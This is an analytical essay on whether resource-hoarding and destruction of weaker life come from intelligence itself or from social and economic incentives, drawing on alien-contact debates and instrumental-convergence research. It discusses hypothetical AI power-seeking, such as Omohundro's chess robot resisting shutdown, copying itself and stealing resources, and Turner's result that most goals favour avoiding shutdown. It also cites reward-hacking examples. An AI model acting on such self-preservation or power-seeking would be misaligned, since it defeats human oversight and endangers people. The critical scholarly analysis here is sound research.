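# Are resource-hoarding and ecological destruction features of intelligence or of social and economic systems?

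## What is being asked, and the two main answers

Many people expect an advanced alien civilisation to hoard resources and destroy weaker life. They disagree about whether such behaviour comes from intelligence itself or from the societies in which humans have so far seen intelligence at work. The physicist Stephen Hawking described the fear in a widely quoted passage from a Discovery Channel television series in April 2010. He suggested that an advanced species might have exhausted its home planet and taken to living in massive ships, raiding other worlds for what it needed. Moskowitz's *If Aliens Exist, They May Come to Get Us, Stephen Hawking Says* reports that, in this scenario, each planet would supply material for more ships, which would reach more planets, with no known limit. Hawking thought a visit to Earth would go much as Columbus's landing went for Native Americans.

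Hawking's evidence was human behaviour. "We only have to look at ourselves," he said, to see how intelligent life might turn into something nobody would want to meet (his remarks were reproduced at the time by Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar exploration). One example is enough to show that this might happen, but to expect it, we have to assume that humans are typical of intelligent species. The philosopher Julian Savulescu replied that aliens might be thoroughly different from humans, and that humans could become the aliens of Hawking's story as their technical power grows.

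One argument for treating humans as typical comes from biology. *The Science of Aliens, Part 3*, in Smithsonian magazine, argues that the laws that produce predation on Earth would probably hold elsewhere, and that a spacefaring species would be at the top of its food chain. It adds that more technology would mean more capacity for damage, as a nuclear bomb does more damage than a stone axe. That capacity affects how bad any harm would be, but whether harm would occur depends on what the aliens want and what constrains them.

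The opposite tradition is older. The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky published a book on life in the universe in 1962, and the American astronomer Carl Sagan co-wrote the expanded 1966 English edition, *Intelligent Life in the Universe*. In a passage that appears in daviddarling.info's *hazards to extraterrestrial civilizations*, they imagine two extremes, in which a technical civilisation either destroys itself within about a hundred years of becoming able to communicate between the stars or "learns to live with itself" and may last well over a hundred million years. In a debate with Pein, *Are Aliens Who Visit Earth Likely to Be Socialist?*, A. M. Gittlitz describes the survivors as having reached a self-sustaining harmony with nature.

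Neither man treated this as settled. Shklovsky's first article on the subject, from 1960, was gloomier. AIP's *Article spotlight* (2026) recounts his view that thinking matter dies, like everything else that comes into being. In the opening chapter of Ponnamperuma and Cameron's *Interstellar Communication* (1974), Sagan estimated how often stars, planets, life and technology arise, and concluded that the number of civilisations now in the galaxy is about a tenth of their average lifetime in years. If they last ten years on average, there is one, our own. If 1 percent of them solve their social problems, avoid ecological catastrophe and survive for a billion years, the average lifetime is ten million years and the galaxy holds about a million. Sagan called this "purely speculative", since nobody knows the lifetime of even one technical society. He also accepted the kind of historical evidence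 Hawking used, deploring the tendency of slightly more advanced civilisations to engulf and destroy the others.

So in Sagan's picture, 99 civilisations in a hundred could be reckless, because a civilisation needs restraint to last and intelligence alone does not produce it. The novelist David Brin, in Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014), complained that Sagan had generalised from humanity's own nuclear danger, with obvious political and moral motives. Sagan's reasoning also has a gap, because self-destruction would not remove a civilisation that managed its own affairs prudently while stripping everyone else's planets. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) describes such a "maximally expansive" civilisation, which grows as fast as it sustainably can and would probably consume Earth's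 resources and destroy humanity if humans got in the way.

### The terms

Intelligence here means the ability to find effective ways to achieve one's goals across many situations. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give nearly the same definition in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts towards goals, whether animal, person, organisation or machine. The definition does not specify the goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends this separation of intelligence from goals for possible artificial minds. Its orthogonality thesis holds that, with some caveats, an agent could have almost any ultimate goal however intelligent or unintelligent it was.

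Some researchers define intelligence more broadly. Dunér (2017), in *On the Plausibility of Intelligent Life on Other Worlds*, includes the ability to understand other minds, because without it a species could not cooperate well enough to build advanced technology. That may be true, but understanding another mind is different from caring what happens to it. Including caring in the definition would assume that intelligent species care about others, which ought to be tested against evidence.

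A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. Money is an instrumental goal for somebody saving for a house and a final goal for a miser. Aliens who simply loved owning planets would be like misers, and their hoarding would show only that they had an odd taste. The more worrying possibility is that agents with quite different final goals would all find planets useful.

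Resource-hoarding means acquiring and holding far more matter, energy or territory than present needs require. Ecological destruction means lasting damage, intended or not, to the living systems of a place. Either can occur without the other. A civilisation could stockpile lifeless asteroids without harming any ecosystem, and a ship with no interest in Earth's resources could release an organism that ruins a continent's ecosystems. Weaker life means beings that cannot resist or bargain with the agent in question. The term is relative, so humans are stronger than gorillas but would probably be weaker than anyone able to cross interstellar space.

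### Three ways of destroying weaker life

An agent may destroy weaker life on purpose, because it wants something from the victims or wants them gone. Baum and colleagues list selfish cases, in which aliens eat humans, enslave them or keep them for entertainment. They also list unselfish cases, in which an agent kills for what it considers the good of others. For example, a civilisation that valued all lives equally might decide that Earth's resources would support more lives without us. Fulton (2011), in *Space Perspectives*, imagines kindly aliens weeding out humans as a pest to save millions of other species.

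Destruction as a side effect requires no attitude toward the victims. Baum and colleagues give the examples of disease, invasive species and accidental crushing, which they compare to humans driving species extinct before discovering them. Part of Hawking's Columbus comparison also fits this category. A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out in a comment that Hawaii lost 80 to 90 percent of its native population after contact that the reader described as almost entirely peaceful.

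An agent may also remove a being that is harmless now but could become a rival. Baum and colleagues suggest that such a pre-emptive strike would be most likely early in a species' expansion, since an expanding civilisation becomes harder to destroy, and that the greenhouse gases humans emit could already make their expansion visible from afar. Another reader of Centauri Dreams quoted the argument for such a strike from the novel *The Killing Star*: every species puts its own survival first, any species that dominates its planet will be ruthless when necessary, and each will assume the same of the others. Someone else in the discussion objected that these premises also fit countries, which are not all trying to wipe each other out. This is a good objection to the claim that fear alone leads to extermination, but it is less reassuring for weaker life, which may be unable to retaliate, trade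 or sign treaties as countries can.

### What "a general feature of intelligence" could mean

On the intelligence view, hoarding and destruction follow, at least by default, from being a highly capable goal-directed agent. The looser phrase "a general feature of intelligence" can refer to four different claims, and people switch between them.

- It always happens. Every sufficiently intelligent agent hoards and destroys, so a single one that could have taken more and chose not to would refute the claim.
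- It is the default unless something prevents it. A comment under Savulescu's post summarises the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in these terms: self-improving artificial intelligences will tend to become dangerously expansionist if nothing counteracts the tendency. Cases of restraint do not refute this claim, but they oblige its defenders to identify what did the preventing. If any fact about a restrained agent may count as the preventer, the claim cannot fail and tells us little.
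- It is what competition leaves standing. Plenty of intelligent beings may be modest, but those that take the most outgrow them and end up making up most of the population. This is a claim about populations, and it could hold just as well of bacteria.
- It merely went along with intelligence in the human case, as having five fingers did. Human history would then give no reason to expect the same of anyone else.

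Hawking recommended looking at ourselves, and doing so shows one case in which destruction accompanied intelligence. To expect the same of aliens, we need an argument that destruction is the default or that competition selects for it.

### What the incentives view could mean

On the incentives view, hoarding and destruction follow from particular social, economic or training incentives, which an intelligent being may or may not face. (Training is the process that shapes an AI system's behaviour.) Supporters of this view disagree about which incentives are responsible.

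Some of them blame capitalism, the system in which private owners run production for profit. Gittlitz reports that Shklovsky, in the Soviet edition of the book, expected a society built on Marxist ideals to overcome capitalism's destructive tendencies. J. Posadas, who led a communist sect from Argentina, argued in 1968 that travel between the stars would require a society "without struggle and antagonisms". More recently, the writer Ted Chiang has connected fears of artificial intelligence with capitalism. If this view is right, societies without capitalism should do much less damage. Corey Pein, answering Gittlitz, objected that socialism is a human concept tied to human history, and that developing space travel does not get rid of right-wing politics.

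A broader version blames any competition in which those who hold back lose out to those who do not, and nobody can enforce limits. Examples include firms in an unregulated market, states in an arms race and herders on a pasture open to all. On this account, a planned economy could be as destructive as a market economy, and a market with enforceable limits could do fairly little damage. Sagan sometimes expressed a similar view. In a passage from *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), included on the quotation page *fermi paradox*, he wrote that the civilisations that survive their dangerous period are those that "place limits on what may and what must not be done".

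Others attribute hoarding and ecological destruction mainly to culture and values. In a 2016 piece for 13.7 Cosmos & Culture, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser imagined aliens who survive for millions of years because they abandon a predatory attitude to their planet and profoundly change their moral values. His aliens also end social inequality, because he argues that poverty and unrest drive people to plunder their surroundings, so his account mixes values with economics. To separate the two, one would look for people who live under the same rules and economy but hold different values and treat the land differently.

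The two main answers overlap more than they seem to. Someone who thinks competition selects for the greedy and someone who blames competition without rules may agree about every mechanism, but disagree about whether intelligent beings can usually escape that kind of competition. A defender of the default claim thinks restraint needs explaining, while a defender of the incentives view looks for the cause of destruction. Both can cite the same fishing village with quotas, but they will disagree about what the villagers would do if the quotas disappeared.

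### Why one species is not enough

Dunér notes that we know of only one technological civilisation. With only one case, we cannot separate causes that arrived together. Humans are intelligent, but they are also social primates with a particular evolutionary past, and their most destructive period coincides with industry, world trade and rival states. Different human societies are poor substitutes for independent cases. Sagan observed in the 1974 chapter that European civilisation had destroyed much of the record of all the others, which leaves little evidence of how they would have developed if left alone.

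Comparing cases can still separate some of the causes. If organisms with almost no intelligence overrun and ruin their surroundings, then intelligence is not necessary for destruction, though it may make destruction faster or more widespread. If societies without markets do the same, capitalism is not necessary either. If other people who are just as intelligent show restraint, then human-level intelligence is not sufficient for destruction. And if people's behaviour changes after the rules change, that suggests the rules are a cause.

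In an experiment described by Smithsonian magazine, a group led by Mike Boots at the University of California, Berkeley, kept larvae of the Indian moth, which sometimes eat one another, in different living conditions. Less selfish behaviour evolved where larvae had to interact more often with their siblings. Changing the larvae's surroundings was enough to alter how selfish their descendants became, without any influence from markets or moral philosophy.

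Results of this kind may not apply to a far more capable agent. People who restrain themselves usually live among others of roughly equal strength, who can punish them or refuse to cooperate, and an agent facing only weaker life would not have that constraint. Observing other civilisations would be the most direct test, but there is no confirmed sign of any. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between this absence and the expectation that so large and old a galaxy should contain many civilisations. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where are they?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, according to NASA's *Do Intelligent Civilizations Across the Galaxies Self-Destruct?* (2017).

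## Whether resources are useful to almost any goal

We need a reason other than human greed or history to expect hoarding from minds unlike our own. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have developed one in detail. They argue that matter, energy, space and time help with nearly every final goal, so a capable agent would gather them whatever it ultimately wanted. Most of these researchers had machines in mind, but the reasoning does not depend on whether the agent is a machine or an animal, so if it is sound, it also applies to extraterrestrials.

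### The argument, premise by premise

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), an early statement of the argument, claims that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short conference talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it would try to stop people from unplugging it. It would also try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", even if its designers had not given it any desire for power. Omohundro argues more generally that space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) help with almost all goals, and that a system has no automatic concern for anyone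 hurt while it collects them.

Bostrom divides the argument into two theses. One is the orthogonality thesis, the separation of intelligence from final goals described earlier. He sees no contradiction in a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human's) whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser has since become the standard example of a capable agent with a pointless goal. Someone might object that a very intelligent being would discover moral truths that would change what it wanted. Bostrom answers that a strong enough desire could override such beliefs, or that an agent might plan brilliantly while lacking whatever faculty grasps moral truths.

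The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are common. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. Evolution seems unlikely to produce a paperclip maximiser, though. Bostrom himself expects an evolved extraterrestrial to have motives related to things like food, injury, predators and offspring, and says a member of a social species might also care about loyalty and reputation.

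Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that a few instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book about superintelligence, compares this to how almost all drivers need to stop for fuel, whatever their destination.

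Applied to hoarding and destruction, the argument has five steps.

1. A highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.
2. For almost any final goal, more resources would improve the agent's prospects of achieving it.
3. The more intelligent an agent is, the better it recognises what would help and the better it is at getting it.
4. So a highly intelligent agent will probably seek resources, and will go on seeking them well past what it needs to survive.
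5. Other living things consist of useful matter and occupy useful places, so an agent that gives them no value will use them up.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that step 2 needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The natural candidate, which Bostrom uses in his definition, is raising the probability of achieving it.

Step 4 also needs a defence, because survival takes very little. Humans gather far more than they need, but Bostrom attributes much of this to social concerns such as status, mates and influence, which a solitary superintelligence would not share. He argues that such an agent could still have reason to acquire more than a modest supply. With mature technology, it could turn extra matter into computers that run its mind faster and for longer, into backups and defences, or into new lives and civilisations, and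 these projects could easily consume more than one planet. Acquiring resources would also take little effort, since one successful launch of a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds, could start the gradual colonisation of much of the observable universe.

He applies this even to an agent that cares only about its home planet. It could use distant resources to calculate better ways of running the planet and to build ever stronger defences around it. This example matters for the question about aliens because it describes a civilisation that strips other star systems with no wish for conquest.

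### A model in which indifference is enough

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, expressed part of this argument mathematically. They model a universe of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region, which may use up or produce resources. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the feasible plan with the highest total score. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score.

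A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that may need resources at the start but gives them back and yields more, as solar panels repay the energy used to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region, and the region offers a cheap lunch that does not interfere with the agent's best plan elsewhere, then at least one of the agent's best plans takes resources from the region. If those resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every best plan takes them. This remains true if the agent cares mildly about the region, as long as the most it could lose there, by its own scoring, is less than its gain elsewhere.

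They illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of digits, 0 or 1. The agent can burn a digit, which yields one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X, or it can use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in every region except one, whose digits do not count toward the goal.

Suppose the agent's own region reads 0000 and its neighbours' region reads 1011. If it leaves the neighbours alone, it can burn two of its own digits to change the other two and score 2. If it burns everything the neighbours have, it scores 4. If it cares about them slightly, counting each 1 in their region as a tenth of a point, sparing them scores 2.3 and burning everything still scores 4.

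Stronger concern for the neighbours would not necessarily help them either. An agent that gave their region a high weight would want to turn it into a row of 1s, even if the neighbours preferred 1011. In the model, the agent burns or rewrites practically every 0 it can reach. The neighbours are safe only if the agent values what they value, or values leaving them alone.

The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect them to seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. They are useful mainly for making the assumptions explicit. The agent has to gain more from taking resources than it loses in doing so, including whatever it uses up to overcome resistance. The model also allows the agent to trade, but only while trade gains it more than force would. And the agent has to be a maximiser, which always chooses the plan with the highest score, even if that plan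 is only slightly better than the alternatives.

Omohundro defends that last assumption with an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, using up time and energy without getting anywhere better. An agent that avoids all such losses must act as if it were maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Omohundro expects self-improving machines to remove their own inconsistencies and so become maximisers of this kind. But the argument is only about consistency, and a person can consistently want something modest, such as a quiet life beside a clean river.

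### Counting goals

We may be able to predict which option an agent will probably choose without knowing its goal. For example, an agent might face a fork where the left branch leads only to outcome A and the right branch leads to a later choice between outcomes B and C. If the agent is never indifferent between two outcomes, neither branch has a downside of its own, and we pick the agent's goal at random without favoring any outcome, then the six possible rankings of A, B and C are equally likely.

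The agent goes left only if A is its favourite, which is true in two of the six rankings (A, B, C and A, C, B). In the other four, two-thirds of the total, its favourite is B or C and it goes right.

The same reasoning works for any number of outcomes. If the right branch leads to a choice among *n* outcomes, there are *n* + 1 outcomes altogether, and each is equally likely to be the favourite. The agent goes left with probability 1/(*n* + 1), so

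probability of going right = *n*/(*n* + 1).

With nine outcomes on the right, the agent goes right nine times in ten, and with 99, it goes right 99 times in a hundred. We can predict this without knowing its goal.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published in conference proceedings in 2021) proves a much more general result of this kind. It uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. The agent's goal is represented by a reward function, which assigns a value to each state.

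The proof pairs goals by swapping rewards. Suppose that one action opens up a part of the world containing a copy of everything the alternative opens up, and perhaps more. If a reward function makes the alternative better, exchanging the rewards of the smaller part with those of its copy gives a reward function that makes the action with more options better. At the fork, for example, exchanging A and B turns the ranking A, B, C into B, A, C, and the agent that went left now goes right. Each goal that favours fewer options therefore has its own partner that favours more, so the action with more options is better for at least as many goals as the alternative.

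Turner and colleagues apply a related theorem to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game stops in a single final state, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of others. For most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's real score, an agent maximising its average reward would avoid being caught right away. The same reasoning suggests that most goals would give an AI system a reason to avoid shutdown.

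### What the count leaves out

The agent at the fork chooses between outcomes but never decides how much to take. The theorem is likewise about having options, not about how much energy or territory an agent collects. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents who care about the long run tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They also write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking behaviour tends to disempower others.

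One agent's power does not always reduce another's. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could change the toppings with a suggestion. Each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody is worse off. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly competitive once people want different things and will not give way. Aliens and humans might well want different things from the same planet, but that is a further assumption about their goals.

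Keeping options open can also favour preservation. Turner and colleagues suggest that, for most goals, an agent in a room with a vase would be mistaken to break it immediately, because it could not undo the damage and would have fewer options left. Extinction is also irreversible. An agent unsure of its future needs would have some reason not to wipe out a species it had barely studied, although clearing the land might open up other options that it wanted more.

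The count also depends on how we divide up outcomes. Suppose we split outcome A into 100 versions that differ only in which sheep the agent counts while doing nothing. The left branch then offers 100 outcomes and the right branch two, so an unbiased draw sends the agent left 100 times in 102. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this objection with an imaginary place called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Anyone who replies that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike must accept that the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

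This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the theorem as a forecast. It weakens Omohundro's informal argument less, because energy is useful for the work it can do, however we count the results.

Real goals are also not an unbiased sample of possible goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad gives the example of choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values he places on the two outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would increase the number of possible rankings that put a crime first, without making him any more likely to commit one.

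Evolution and culture would shape the goals of extraterrestrials, as upbringing does in Thorstad's argument. Those goals would not be random, but they could be biased either towards concern for others or, if competition rewards it, towards acquisition.

### From useful to pursued without limit

Suppose that resources really would help with almost any goal. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people tend to run together.

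- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power or resources, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

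Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit with the single word "implying". Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He pursues money in the sense that he hopes for his monthly pay, but far fewer people would pursue it by robbing a bank, and hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not only because they expect to fail. Hawking's scenario of nomads raiding planets depends on something like Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, with weaker life in place of humanity.

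The bank example shows that an agent can find something useful and still not pursue it. The example depends on Thorstad having other values that compete with his interest in money, and a paperclip maximiser has no competing values. So the disagreement is largely about how often very capable agents would lack them.

The main reason to expect such a lack in AI is that training can instil the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another agent, trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, learned to chop as fast as possible, and when researchers moved it to new surroundings, it deforested them. This small-scale ecological destruction fits the incentives view rather well, since the habit came from the training conditions and the system was very simple.

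Thorstad doubts that more capable systems would go wrong so badly. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is fairly weak evidence, because a system can state a moral objection in conversation without acting on it when carrying out a task.

Even an agent without scruples has to consider costs. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and develop advanced technology, because that would delay the milk. Some people reply that costs would be trivial for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a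 cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes that costs are low is assuming something about the agent's desires, which we should not do under the orthogonality thesis.

Gallow then tests the convergence thesis by drawing an agent's desires at random. Each complete way the world might turn out receives a random value, with the same average for all of them, and the value of one tells us nothing about the value of another. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more acts to choose from, or when choices follow one another, Gallow finds three biases:

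- towards acts that leave less to chance;
- towards keeping one's present desires;
- towards acts that allow more choices later, as at the fork.

These biases can be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, the agent chooses the one that leaves least to chance about 38 percent of the time, and the other two about 33 and 29 percent of the time. An unbiased agent would choose each a third of the time. Gallow finds no bias towards acquiring resources as such, and concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

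Gallow's result that the odds between two acts are even is compatible with the best plan usually starting with collecting resources. Suppose an agent has 1,010 possible plans, each equally likely to be the best, and 1,000 of them begin with collecting fuel. No plan has an advantage over any other, yet the best plan begins with collecting fuel about 99 percent of the time. Gallow's assumption that the values of different worlds are unrelated is also doubtful, since an agent that likes one world full of paperclips will probably like another.

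In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow challenged critics to say which other probability distribution over desires they would use. The challenge is fair, because anyone who claims that most goals favour hoarding has to define "most", and there are no data on actual alien goals to settle it.

Tarsney's results support the convergence thesis more strongly. He also gives agents random goals, but under weaker conditions: no outcome has an advantage over any other, no pattern of values is impossible, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. He treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that allows everything another allows and something extra. If the position extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose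 it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Extra money, energy or computing power might extend possibilities in this way, so Tarsney counts the result as some support for convergence on resources. He adds that this is heavily idealised, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

When neither position includes everything in the other, the prediction can fail completely. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power could predict the choices of random agents. His proof compares two kinds of power, which can be illustrated with ten outcomes. One lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 3/12, leaving the rest at 1/12 each.

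Suppose an agent faces ten equally likely outcomes and can either rule one out or boost one, making it three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and the remaining one at 0. It can expect 1 from ruling out the bad outcome, but only 11/12 from boosting a good one. An agent that is hard to please values a single outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. It can expect 1/9 from ruling out an outcome it doesn't value and 3/12 from boosting its favourite. The two agents therefore want different kinds of power, and we cannot say which kind an agent will seek unless we know which sort of agent it is.

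Tarsney thinks the instrumental convergence thesis is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers would have reason to seek such power, unless they already expected a very good result without it or would have to give up a lot to seek it. The thesis may be of little use for predicting behaviour in a world of many comparably powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

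By this argument, extraterrestrials are most worrying when they are much stronger than the life they meet, because they could then come close to absolute power over the planets they reach, which they could not do among equals. But the exception for agents that already have good prospects could cover many cases, since a civilisation able to travel between stars might have most of what it wants at home.

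### When an agent has enough

A satiable goal is one that a limited amount of resources can fully meet, such as delivering a quart of milk. Aliens with satiable goals might still keep collecting resources after they had enough to meet them. Bostrom argues that even an agent whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips might never stop. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there really were 32 and that each met the specification. It could then collect more resources for further checks, because each check would still add some certainty, though less than the one before.

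Bostrom makes this conditional on there being "no relevant cost to the agent" of continuing to check, and a small calculation shows why that matters. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that something is wrong with the paperclips, and that each round of checks removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The first round raises the probability of success by 0.0009, the next by 0.00009 and the next by 0.000009. The gain never falls to zero, so an agent will continue for ever if checking has no downside for it. Now suppose each round is as bad for the agent as losing one chance in a million of success. A fourth round would add only 0.0000009, which is too little to make up for that, so the agent stops after three.

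Bostrom is therefore right that a limit on what an agent wants does not by itself limit what it uses, because its desire for certainty may have no limit. But the agent will keep accumulating resources endlessly only if it gives up nothing by doing so. An agent with several goals gives up something else it could have done each time it runs another check. If an agent cares only about having 32 paperclips, the only possible downside of continuing is a risk to the paperclips. An inspection might bend one, or a fleet of probes might provoke a rival. A very powerful agent might make those risks tiny, so Bostrom's argument is most convincing for single-minded agents with overwhelming power. It is much less convincing for beings with many wants, like those that evolved on Earth.

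Some goals also give an agent no reason to keep checking its work forever. If the goal is to have 32 paperclips by Friday, nothing the agent does on Saturday can help. An agent might also accept any plan whose expected result is good enough, a policy called satisficing that the social scientist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956. Once it was 99.9 percent sure of its paperclips, it would have no reason to continue. But satisficing does not prevent an agent from doing far more than necessary. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it would make an AI system safe, because an agent could get a good-enough result by building a powerful machine that does maximise.

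Diminishing returns have a similar effect. A second planet may matter less to a civilisation than its first, and a thousandth may hardly matter at all, but accumulation stops only when the next planet is worth less than the resources needed to acquire it. Bostrom expects expansion to require fewer resources as technology improves, so it might continue indefinitely even if its benefits fall steeply. Impatience would not necessarily end it either, because an agent that gives little weight to the distant future discounts the resources later expeditions will use as well as their rewards. Bostrom accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents whose spaceflight uses too many resources, and that latecomers may find everything already taken.

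Moral constraints, unlike costs, are not weighed against gains. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent's concern for a region is a number that a large enough gain elsewhere outweighs. A being that refuses on principle to take inhabited planets does not make that comparison. Bostrom allows for something like this when he suggests that a superintelligence without serious rivals might decline to develop a technology because a final value requires it to abstain or because it has made a binding commitment. Tarsney notes that if agents can dislike seeking power as such, then there is no kind of power that every agent is certain to pursue. He adds that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it just as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it. For the same reason, moral constraints are evidence of restraint only in beings that we have some reason to think would adopt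 them.

Weaker values can restrain an agent too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that states seek power without obliterating all their competitors, and suggest that a state may care at least modestly about the welfare of people elsewhere. The more an agent must give up to spare weaker life, the more it would have to care about that life. States can also retaliate against each other, so we can't tell from their behaviour how much such concern would restrain them on its own.

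An agent whose final goals include restraint has a reason to keep that restraint, because goal preservation is on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. If it does not want to take inhabited worlds, it would not want its later self to take them either. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper whose co-authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes this part of the thesis, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, a restrained civilisation could become a greedy one, or the reverse, without any failure of intelligence.

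## Whether a stronger mind would leave room for weaker life

An agent that wants vast resources might still leave inhabited planets alone, because they hold only a tiny share of the resources in space. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would not need Earth. The same argument could apply to extraterrestrials crossing a galaxy full of lifeless rock.

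### The price of a patch of sunlight

We can work out the price for an agent that wants all of the Sun's light. It might build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around a star, and to spare Earth it would have to leave a gap for the light that now falls here. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius *R* of about 6,370 kilometres, at a distance *d* of about 150 million kilometres. Sunlight spreads evenly over a sphere of radius *d*, so Earth's share is

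π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The agent could leave the gap and still have more than 99.9999999 percent of the light.

Keeping only the people alive might take much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 billion watts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes far more light because crops capture little of what falls on them, but the total would still be small.

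Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, replied in a 2024 essay that an agent needs a reason to make even a small sacrifice. His example was the businessman Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he put at $170 billion. The same tiny fraction of that fortune is $77, yet nobody can expect $77 from Arnault just because he wouldn't miss it. Some readers objected that Arnault has given millions to charity. Yudkowsky's point was that a rich man gives to causes he cares about, and we can't tell from his wealth alone whether you are one of them.

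The comparison is slightly unfair to people who expect a stronger mind to spare Earth, because Arnault would have to pick you out of billions of possible recipients, whereas an agent enclosing the Sun can't avoid deciding what happens to Earth. Many people who would never give a stranger $77 wouldn't steal it from one either. But they refrain because of some motive, such as conscience or fear of the police, so Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system doesn't protect anyone by itself.

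### Extinction as a side effect

Nate Soares, whose theorem about indifferent agents appeared in the last section, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that such an agent could use both the asteroids and the biosphere, so it would not have to choose between them. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The agent would make use of living things if they contained more energy than it took to collect them. Even if it left them alone, it would freeze the Earth if it enclosed the Sun.

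Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. If that is right, the energy from burning all life on Earth would be negligible to an agent planning for a billion years, but it might matter to one in a hurry. Soares points out that a faster start would let the agent's probes reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry too far away.

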